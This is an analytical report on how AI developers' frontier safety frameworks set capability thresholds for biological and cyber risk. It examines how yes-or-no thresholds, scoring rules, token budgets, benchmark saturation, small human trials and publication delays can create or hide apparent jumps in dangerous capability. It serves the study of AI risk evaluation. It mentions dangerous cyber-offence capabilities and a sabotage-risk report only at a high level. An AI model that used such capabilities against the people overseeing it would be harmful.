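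Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, each the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. For each level, Google sets an alert threshold to flag models that might reach it before the next full assessment. An alert leads to closer analysis. If the model is far from the level, Google may simply adjust the alert threshold.

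Anthropic first used fixed tests to decide whether a model had reached a threshold, but dropped them in October 2024. Since then it has had to argue that a model is far enough below the threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the company's board to approve them in advance. The change affects decisions in uncertain cases, because a developer that can't show a model is below the threshold has to treat it as having reached it.

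### The wording of the levels

The table gives the key phrases for biology and cyber from OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Anthropic's July 2026 policy. A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Level | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
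| OpenAI: Critical | "can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can carry out all the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat "without human intervention" | Develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for a wide range of well-defended critical systems with no human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from "only a high level desired goal" |
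| Anthropic: non-novel weapons | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain weapons, and use them, with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | No threshold |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons | No threshold |

Two of these definitions use a fixed, older baseline. OpenAI's High level for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares it with the best AI models of 2023. Uplift trials usually compare a model with the internet at the time of the trial, which may already include AI help. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's definition even if a current trial found little uplift. The advantage of a fixed baseline is that a model does not look safer merely because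 similar models have spread.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed its two lower levels, "low" and "medium", because they had played no practical part in its decisions. Anthropic has changed its wording more. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs. In February 2026, it rewrote the whole policy, separating novel from non-novel weapons and dropping nuclear and radiological ones. It revised the threshold for novel weapons again in May. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the February rewrite also removed references to cyber operations. Cyber operations had never been a formal category, but Anthropic had listed them as a capability under active assessment.

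The amount of harm that counts as severe also varies. OpenAI's own framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU laws, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Yet the two upper biology tiers in the second framework repeat the first framework's High and Critical definitions almost word for word.

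### How a cut-off turns steady growth into a step

Suppose a developer releases a model every four months, and each scores 7 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous capability. The developer treats a score of 60 as the dangerous level.

| Release | Score | Cut at 60 | Cut at 50 (10-point margin) | Another developer's cut at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 40 | no | no | no |
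| May, year 1 | 47 | no | no | yes |
| September, year 1 | 54 | no | yes | yes |
| January, year 2 | 61 | yes | yes | yes |
| May, year 2 | 68 | yes | yes | yes |

With a threshold of 60, the answers are no, no, no, yes, yes. Someone who saw only these answers might conclude that the models suddenly became dangerous in January of year 2, although the January model improved no more than the others did. A 10-point safety margin would move the first yes one model earlier, to September, with the same scores. A second developer with equally good models and a threshold of 45 would report its first yes in May of year 1, eight months before the first developer's original date.

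A yes-or-no verdict can also fail to reflect a large increase in score. If the last model had scored 95 instead of 68, the verdicts would have been the same.

The margin is still useful because scores are uncertain. If the standard error is 4 points, a model whose true level is 61 will score below 60 about 40% of the time, but below 50 only 0.3% of the time. However, setting the cut at 50 also produces more false alarms. A model whose true level is 54 will get a yes 84% of the time.

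Developers also need a margin because they do not test continuously. A simple rule would be:

margin = expected gain before the next assessment + allowance for measurement error

If scores rise 7 points per model and each model is assessed once, a margin of 10 points leaves 3 for error. Faster progress requires a larger margin, so the answer becomes yes even earlier. Google's framework lets the company change its alert thresholds when models improve too quickly for the existing buffer. An early alert may therefore reflect a forecast of faster progress as well as the model's score.

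Choosing the size of the margin has been difficult. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in the scale of training, but the company dropped that figure in October 2024 because it could not predict precisely how large a buffer it needed. Anthropic had also found that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer. It considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving "more smoothly with scale".

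### Reached, or only not ruled out

The evidence about a model usually supports a range of possible capability levels, from a lower bound L to an upper bound U. If T is the threshold, there are three possible findings:

- U < T: the developer can rule the level out
- L < T ≤ U: the developer cannot rule it out
- L ≥ T: the model has reached the level

A cautious developer applies the same safeguards in the second case as in the third. According to OpenAI's governance framework, the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Greater uncertainty alone can then produce a yes, because a wider range raises U.

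The table lists the main decisions on biology and cyber, plus two earlier "no" verdicts for comparison. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's stricter set of safeguards.

| Date | Model | Decision | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic decides that it does not need ASL-3 | Ruled out |
| Spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google reports a cyber alert | Level not reached, alert only |
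| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic applies ASL-3 because of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Not ruled out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's first High rating in biology | Not ruled out |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google reports an alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Alert only |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's first High rating in cyber | Not ruled out |
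| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic restricts access to selected organizations | No formal cyber level |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI rates it High in cyber | Critical not reached |
| August 7, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, before release | OpenAI announces that it may be Critical in cyber | Not ruled out |
| September 1, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, before release | OpenAI designates it Critical in cyber | Reached |

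When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. It applied them anyway, partly to test and refine them before they became necessary, and kept the option of relaxing them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. The safeguards included classifiers (smaller models that check requests and answers for dangerous content) and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing them for future models, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need them.

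It is easy to miss the difference between a model reaching a capability threshold and being treated as if it had. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader quoted Anthropic's description of a "precautionary and provisional action" and was still unsure how the company separated the two. Saying that Claude became able to help novices make weapons in May 2025 would misstate what Anthropic found.

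OpenAI's first High ratings were also precautionary. The company took precautions with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and use software, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did the same in cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it later described as the first model it had "treated as High capability" in that area.

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, citing the model's hacking ability, but this was not a threshold decision because the company's policy had no cyber threshold by then. A history based only on formal thresholds would omit one of the most important release decisions of 2026.

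### Astra's change of status

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a model. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, began monitoring everything it did as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

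Twenty-five days later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the level. Both announcements use the April 2025 definition of Critical, so the definition does not explain the change. OpenAI attributes it to more evidence and further tests. The model may also have improved during those weeks, since OpenAI had paused only part of its training. Even so, the change from "cannot rule out" to "reached" mainly reflects what OpenAI had learned about Astra, and plotting it as a jump in ability between August and September would be a mistake.

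The public evidence is not enough to show whether Astra meets every part of the definition, which requires exploits in "many" hardened systems "without human intervention". The expert-led tests covered only one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, although Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during a separate benchmark. Readers have to trust OpenAI's judgement that this ability extends to many critical systems.

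Under the 2025 framework, a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and to protect the model even during development. In practice, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and many of the stricter controls began before the formal designation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that new versions had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the public release on September 3, two days after the designation. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work.

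### Why safety tests stop working once models pass experts

Many of the tests behind these decisions can support only the conclusion that a model has not reached a threshold. According to OpenAI's governance framework, some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them does not establish that it has.

Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that every dangerous model would pass a certain quick test. If the model fails, the chance falls to zero. If it passes, the change depends on how many harmless models pass too:

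chance of danger after a pass = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × share of harmless models that pass)

If 90% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 22%. In 2023, models usually failed such tests, which gave developers a clear no. Once nearly every new model passes, developers learn almost nothing from the test, even though the questions and scoring haven't changed.

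Models began to beat experts on most biology benchmarks. METR points out that this shortens a benchmark's useful life, because much of its value lay in confirming that models were still worse than experts, and models often overtake experts within months. The annual cost of benchmarks is therefore closer to that of human trials than the initial price suggests.

Anthropic (2026) calls the result a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests cannot show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a large wet-lab trial and considered the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended. By February 2026, the company also found it harder to rule out its threshold for automating AI research without relying on subjective assessments.

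Evidence that a model has crossed a threshold is easier to get in cyber than in biology. Testers can ask a model to attack a real, well-defended product in isolation and check whether the attack works. In biology, they cannot let a novice build a weapon to see whether the model helped enough, so they infer the answer from safe substitutes. This probably helps explain why OpenAI could find that Astra had reached a cyber level, while the first biology decisions at both companies were precautionary.

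### The case for yes-or-no levels

With a binary level, people know when to act. OpenAI says it reduced its framework to two levels because they "map to specific operational commitments". Even an accurate medium rating is of little practical use if it doesn't change how a company trains or releases a model.

Levels can also make a company prepare in advance. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, because it could not release a model above the threshold without the required safeguards. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own policy, but it did introduce safeguards in 2025. Other developers adopted similar frameworks within months, and some added their own filters for biological weapons.

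Outsiders can check some binary commitments fairly easily, such as whether the promised safeguards were in place on the release date of a model that a company had declared High or in need of ASL-3. They can do much less to check whether the company should have made that declaration, because it depends on internal tests and judgement.

Binary levels are also useful when it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold, because a developer can install a filter as a precaution without knowing whether the model scores 58 or 62. This is sensible if the burden of safeguards is small compared with the harm they might prevent. If the model is actually below the threshold, the result is mainly unnecessary spending and some mistaken refusals.

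### The case against

A yes-or-no verdict discards most of the information in the scores. It treats a model just above the threshold the same as one far above it, but differently from a nearly identical one just below. Anthropic had reached a similar view by March 2025, and dropped a commitment to define the tests for each next safety level in advance because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

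A precautionary yes also persuades other people less than a company might hope. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to create agreement about when the whole industry and governments should act, but its uncertainty about whether models had passed them produced a "weak external case" for action. Using the same label for a danger the company found and one it could not rule out makes the problem worse, because critics can point out that the company never found the danger.

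Severe consequences can bias a threshold decision. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since this would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. They do not show that Anthropic ever made a false declaration. But the more a company stands to lose by declaring that a model has reached a threshold, the harder it is for outsiders to trust the company's own judgement that it has not.

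The commitments are also less firm than a yes-or-no answer implies, so two models with the same rating may get different safeguards. Anthropic's earlier policy allowed weaker safeguards if competitors were releasing similar models without equivalent protection, and the 2026 version no longer implies that the company would pause. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google also considers what other public models can already do.

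### Proposals for graded reporting

OpenAI planned graded reporting as early as its first framework, intending to publish current risk levels in each area before and after safeguards. Its newer governance framework has three tiers for cyber risks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. CBRN Tier 1 includes minor help to experts, which falls below the High level in the main framework. Three tiers preserve more information than a single threshold, but each boundary is another point where a small difference in capability could change the classification.

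In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks below its Critical levels. There is one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but none for cyber. Models that reach a tracked level get safeguards in proportion to the lower risk. The METR post recommends a similar separation by time, with companies asking first when they must start building safeguards and then when those safeguards must work reliably. The first date has to come months before the second, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes well.

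Anthropic has moved furthest from yes-or-no decisions. Every three to six months, it now publishes a Risk Report that estimates the overall risk from its models and explains why it continued to develop and release them. The reports also cover models used only inside the company if those models pose significant additional risks. Before it began these reports, Anthropic had already published a report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, even though it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

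Williams and Freund welcome the added detail but see two weaknesses. A pause would alarm the public more than a report that describes an unacceptable risk but still justifies a release. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version, while its policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. A graded scale does not remove a company's incentive to understate danger, and it may make understating danger easier, since moving an estimate from "moderate" to "fairly low" attracts less attention than changing a yes to a no.

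A company could keep a binary trigger for safeguards and also publish the measurements behind it. In the worked example, it could report that the September model scored 54 (95% interval 46 to 62), that the dangerous level is 60, and that scores rise by 7 points per model. Readers would see that the model might already be above the dangerous level and that the next one would probably cross it. They could also compare developers that use different cut-offs. But this requires a test that can still distinguish between strong models and whose scores have a known relation to real harm. No biology test in use in 2026 clearly meets both conditions.

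## How test design creates or hides steps

Developers' cut-offs can make gradual gains look like a jump. Choices that testers make before anyone applies a cut-off can do the same, or can hide a real jump. These choices include how to score a long task, how much text a model may use on it, and how many people to recruit for a trial.

### Scoring a long chain as pass or fail

A run on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, counts as complete only if the agent gets through all 32 steps. If the steps are independent and the agent has the same probability p of passing each one, then:

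completion rate = p³²

average steps before the first failure = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p)

| Chance of passing each step | Completion rate | Average steps before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 23 |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 98% multiplies average progress by 2.7 and the completion rate by 15. Testing each agent only ten times would exaggerate the contrast. The agent at 90% would fail all ten attempts about 70% of the time, while the one at 98% would almost certainly succeed at least once. Testers would probably report that only the second agent can complete the range.

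Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to find the longest chain that a model completes with probability s:

length = ln s / ln p

A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 95% per step, the length rises to about 14 steps, and at 98% to about 34. To go from 8 steps to 16 and then to 32, a model has to improve from 91.7% per step to 95.8% and then to 97.9%. Task length can therefore grow exponentially while the gains in per-step success get smaller.

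In real ranges, the steps vary in difficulty. If all steps were equally hard, the average number of steps that UK AISI reported for Claude Opus 4.6 (16) and the earlier checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview (22) would imply that they completed the full range in about 22% and 46% of runs. The actual rates were zero and 30%. This is another sign that the harder steps come late in the chain, although ten runs each are too few to rule out chance.

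Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a difficulty rating for simulated attacks that gives most weight to the hardest step. On its scale, which usually runs from 0 to 10, two steps rated 3.0 combine to 3.7, while a 3.0 and a 1.9 combine to 3.2. The ratings reflect how hard each step would be for a person, which may differ from how hard it is for a model.

Even a partial-credit score can jump when a model improves at a single hard step. In a 32-step chain, an agent might pass the 17th step 10% of the time and each of the other 31 steps 99% of the time. If a new model raises the pass rate on the 17th step to 80%, the completion rate rises from 7% to 59% and average progress from 16 steps to 25. Both increases are real, but they come from one skill and provide little information about the other 31 steps.

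Models may also become less reliable as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Most were almost perfect on the first step, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the 15th turn. Models also made more mistakes when the researchers planted errors in the record of their earlier answers, though reasoning models did not.

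Long chains are harder than p³² implies if errors lead to more errors, but easier if an agent notices a failed step and tries again. A change in how models work can therefore let them complete much longer tasks, even if they were already good at single steps. In the same study, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in one reply without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed more than 100.

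### The dispute over emergent abilities

The idea that scoring can create apparent jumps comes from a debate about larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper argued that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities, which raised the worry that dangerous abilities might appear without warning.

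Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. They applied the chain calculation to the pieces of an answer. If a model gets each of L pieces right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L, which can rise sharply while p rises smoothly.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of scoring method can make an ability seem to appear suddenly, using arithmetic problems and OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When only exactly correct answers earned credit, the ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models, but counting the wrong digits in the same answers showed smooth improvement with model size. Longer tests also showed that the smaller models sometimes got the exact answer right,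 although a short test had suggested that they never did.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the claimed cases appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing models by choosing a suitable cut-off.

The choice of metric does not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions throughout training. Performance rose sharply once a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the researchers scored the probability it gave to the correct answer. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some reported jumps.

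Averaging across training runs can also hide jumps in performance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes cases where results from repeated runs cluster around two values. If a skill appears abruptly in some runs but not in others, the average score may still rise smoothly.

Schaeffer and colleagues show that pass-or-fail scoring can create a jump in measured performance. This is a reason to check for the effect in a cyber range, but it does not establish that scoring caused any particular result. Their experiments compared models of different sizes, whereas most of the biological and cyber record compares releases over time. They also did not claim that real emergence was impossible.

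Another reply is that the arithmetic is right but whole-task success is what matters. An intruder who completes 30 of 32 steps may leave without the data, and a laboratory procedure with one fatal error produces nothing. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that economic value may depend on the length of task a model can finish. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on what people care about.

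If only completed attacks cause harm, a jump in the completion rate is a real jump in danger, even when the underlying skill grew smoothly. But partial scores are better for predicting when that jump will come. An agent whose success rate per step rises from 90% to 95% still fails most of its runs, while its average progress rises from 9 steps to 15. Partial progress can also be harmful in itself, for example if an intruder steals passwords before getting stuck.

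### Token budgets

A score also depends on when testers stop an attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint study with Irregular that tested models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. The recent models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was typical in the field, while older models gained less.

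Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points for each of the 4.6 doublings.

A fixed budget cap can hide a jump in capability if newer models benefit more from a larger budget. Suppose each doubling of the budget adds 1 percentage point to an older model's success rate and 6 percentage points to a newer one's.

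| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 24% |
| Newer model | 25% | 51% |

The newer model leads by 5 points with the small budget and by 27 with the large one. If testers treat 50% as a warning level, the newer model reaches it only with the large budget. Testers who raise the budget between the two models will report a gain of 31 points without knowing how much of it came from the model rather than the larger budget.

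AISI keeps a 2.5-million-token cap on its time-horizon tests so that it can compare models over time. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The cap is reasonable for measuring a trend, but the results understate what an attacker who paid for more tokens could do. They probably also understate how fast that ability is growing, since recent models gain the most from extra tokens.

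In the joint study, AISI could not fully separate the models' contribution from that of the software that condensed their earlier work, and the samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely. The finding may not apply outside cyber tasks, since, according to AISI, METR's results suggest that the gains may not continue at high budgets for all software tasks.

A larger token budget is affordable for a single attempt. AISI's attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. The expense comes from running many tasks several times each. Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure falls while extra tokens turn failures into successes, then rises once they mostly prolong attempts that fail anyway.

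### Tests that are too hard or too easy

A test can hide a large improvement if all models score near zero or all score near the maximum. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored similarly on cyber benchmarks they had nearly saturated, but Epoch AI found a clear gap between the two models on newer, harder benchmarks.

Replacing a saturated test with a harder one lowers scores, which makes progress difficult to follow across tests. Testers can put both tests on the same scale if some models take both. Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one, model B scores 50% on the easy test, and model C scores 50% on the hard test. On the curve used earlier for easy and hard cyber tests, A's ability is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 2 units below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 4 units harder, and C is 4 units more capable than B, although both scored 50% and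 they never took the same test.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply this idea to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The model is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. The units are arbitrary, so the team sets one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its α to 1. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

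Putting scores on a common scale cannot recover information that was not collected in the tests. When α is 1, the standard error of a model's estimated ability is 0.2 units if it scores 50% on a 100-task test and 0.7 units if it scores 98%. A perfect score sets no upper limit on the ability estimate.

When a benchmark is new and few models have done well on it, there is little evidence of how difficult it is. Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of such benchmarks, which could make the first model to do well look more exceptional than it is.

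The method also assumes that one number can describe a model, although some models are better at particular kinds of work. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. If developers or testers add several coding benchmarks at once, Claude's score on the common scale may rise partly because the mix of tests changed.

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test whether their scale could detect a sudden acceleration. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of the simulations with steady growth. They recommend treating such a result as a reason to investigate, alongside other evidence. Applied to real models, the method found that growth became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just below their threshold of a twofold increase.

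Time horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, which avoids arbitrary units but can distort the size of a gain. METR's usual method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 2 minutes.

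Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small improvement can move a model across the flat region and look like a jump. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially. AISI's cyber tasks may not have the same flat region. If they do, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon falls inside it, and some of the increase since then was easier than the growth multiples suggest.

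### Trials too small to detect gradual gains

In human trials, the number of participants limits how small an effect researchers can detect. Statistical power is the chance that a trial finds a significant difference when an effect of a given size is real. For a two-sided test at the usual 0.05 level, the number of people needed for 80% power is approximately:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

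In the Active Site laboratory trial, 6.6% of the control group completed the core tasks. Detecting a doubling of that rate, to 13.2%, would take about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers had expected 18.8% of the control group to succeed. Detecting a doubling from that rate takes only about 86 people per group. The tasks were harder than expected, so there were too few successes to compare. A difficult task may make a trial more realistic, but it also makes a moderate benefit harder to detect.

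A series of trials the size of Active Site's could make steady growth look like a step. The table assumes 77 people per group and a constant 6.6% success rate in the control group.

| True completion rate with AI | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
| 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% |

The completion rate rises by 5 points each time, but the most likely sequence of findings is no significant effect in the first two trials and a significant effect in the next two. Readers who treat "not significant" as "no effect" would conclude that the models suddenly became useful.

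The first significant result would also tend to exaggerate the effect. If the control group again had a success rate of 6.6%, the AI group would need a rate of nearly 17% for the difference to be significant. A model that truly doubles the rate adds 6.6 points, so a trial of it could reach significance only by overestimating the gain as at least 10 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns about both missed effects and inflated estimates.

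Researchers also have to decide which errors matter most. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm, and recommends 95% power, which would take about 530 people per group in this example. The paper also recommends lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, with both the corrected and uncorrected p-values published. A stricter significance level would instead reduce false alarms, but at a level of 0.005, the trial would need about 540 people per group even with 80% power.

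With a fixed number of participants, a stricter significance level makes a test more likely to miss a real effect. The argument for high statistical power is stronger when deciding on precautions, because a developer can relax a safeguard after a false alarm. A claim that a model has definitely helped people build something dangerous needs stronger evidence.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that practical limits may force researchers to use smaller samples than they would like. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a 640-person version of the $1.9 million Active Site trial would cost about $8 million. It should cost less, because METR reports that most of the costs are fixed. Researchers can also learn more from each participant by recording how far they got, as Hong and colleagues did, instead of only whether they finished.

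### Results that arrive after newer models

Slow publication can also distort the order of events. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, but its results were published in February 2026. By then o3 had been out for ten months, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models earlier that month. A timeline based on publication dates would place the finding of no clear advantage in early 2026, although it describes the models of mid-2025.

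The same error could make a later trial's result look like a sudden change. If researchers tested the models of early 2026 and published a clear benefit in early 2027, readers might think novices began to benefit only in 2027. The delay between testing and publication matters most when models improve quickly. If cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, they would grow more than fourfold in ten months.

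Out-of-date models are common in other research too. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It used Epoch AI's index of general capability to compare those models with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. At the recent pace of progress, 14 points a year, that gap is about nine months, not counting the time from testing to publication.

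That estimate is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave a test date. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model scored on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. Some of the gap also comes from researchers choosing cheaper models when stronger ones were available. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts nevertheless presented their conclusions as about "AI" in general.

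METR's post proposes trials every six months, each covering several models. The trials would also check whether the benchmarks that companies run on every new model are still a good guide to how much the models help people. The trials would make trends easier to follow, especially if the tasks stayed the same.

Running a trial every six months would not by itself remove the delay. If each trial starts with the newest models, lasts two months and takes another six to publish, its results describe models that are at least eight months old at publication and 14 months old just before the next results appear. Cutting the time to publication to one month would reduce those figures to three and nine months. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* cautions that ethical review, experiments and interpretation can together take weeks to months.

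METR also suggests a continuous trial that would recruit new participants as companies release new models. This would shorten the wait for evidence on each model but leave fewer participants to test it. If a trial recruited 640 people a year and divided them among four releases, each release would have 80 people with AI and 80 without. That is about the size of the Active Site trial, which was too small to detect a doubling reliably. Combining the control groups would help, as long as the internet tools available to them did not change during the year.

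### Distortions and remedies

| Design choice | Likely distortion | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring of a long chain | Makes gradual gains look like a step | Report the steps completed as well as the completion rate |
| Few attempts per model | Makes a low success rate look like zero | Run more attempts and give confidence intervals |
| A low, fixed token budget | Hides or delays gains that need longer attempts | Report success at several budgets |
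| A larger budget for newer models | Creates or enlarges a step | Rerun older models with the same budget |
| A test that is too hard or nearly saturated | Hides differences between models | Use tests with a wide range of difficulty |
| Replacing an old test with a harder one | Makes scores fall, then rise again | Run some models on both tests and use a common scale |
| Human time as the measure of difficulty | Can make a small gain look large, or a large one small | Check how difficulty for models changes with human time |
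| A small human trial | Hides moderate uplift, then exaggerates the first significant result | Recruit more people, record partial progress and report the uncertainty |
| Slow publication | Dates a change too late and mixes up the order of events | Order results by model release date and repeat trials on a regular schedule |
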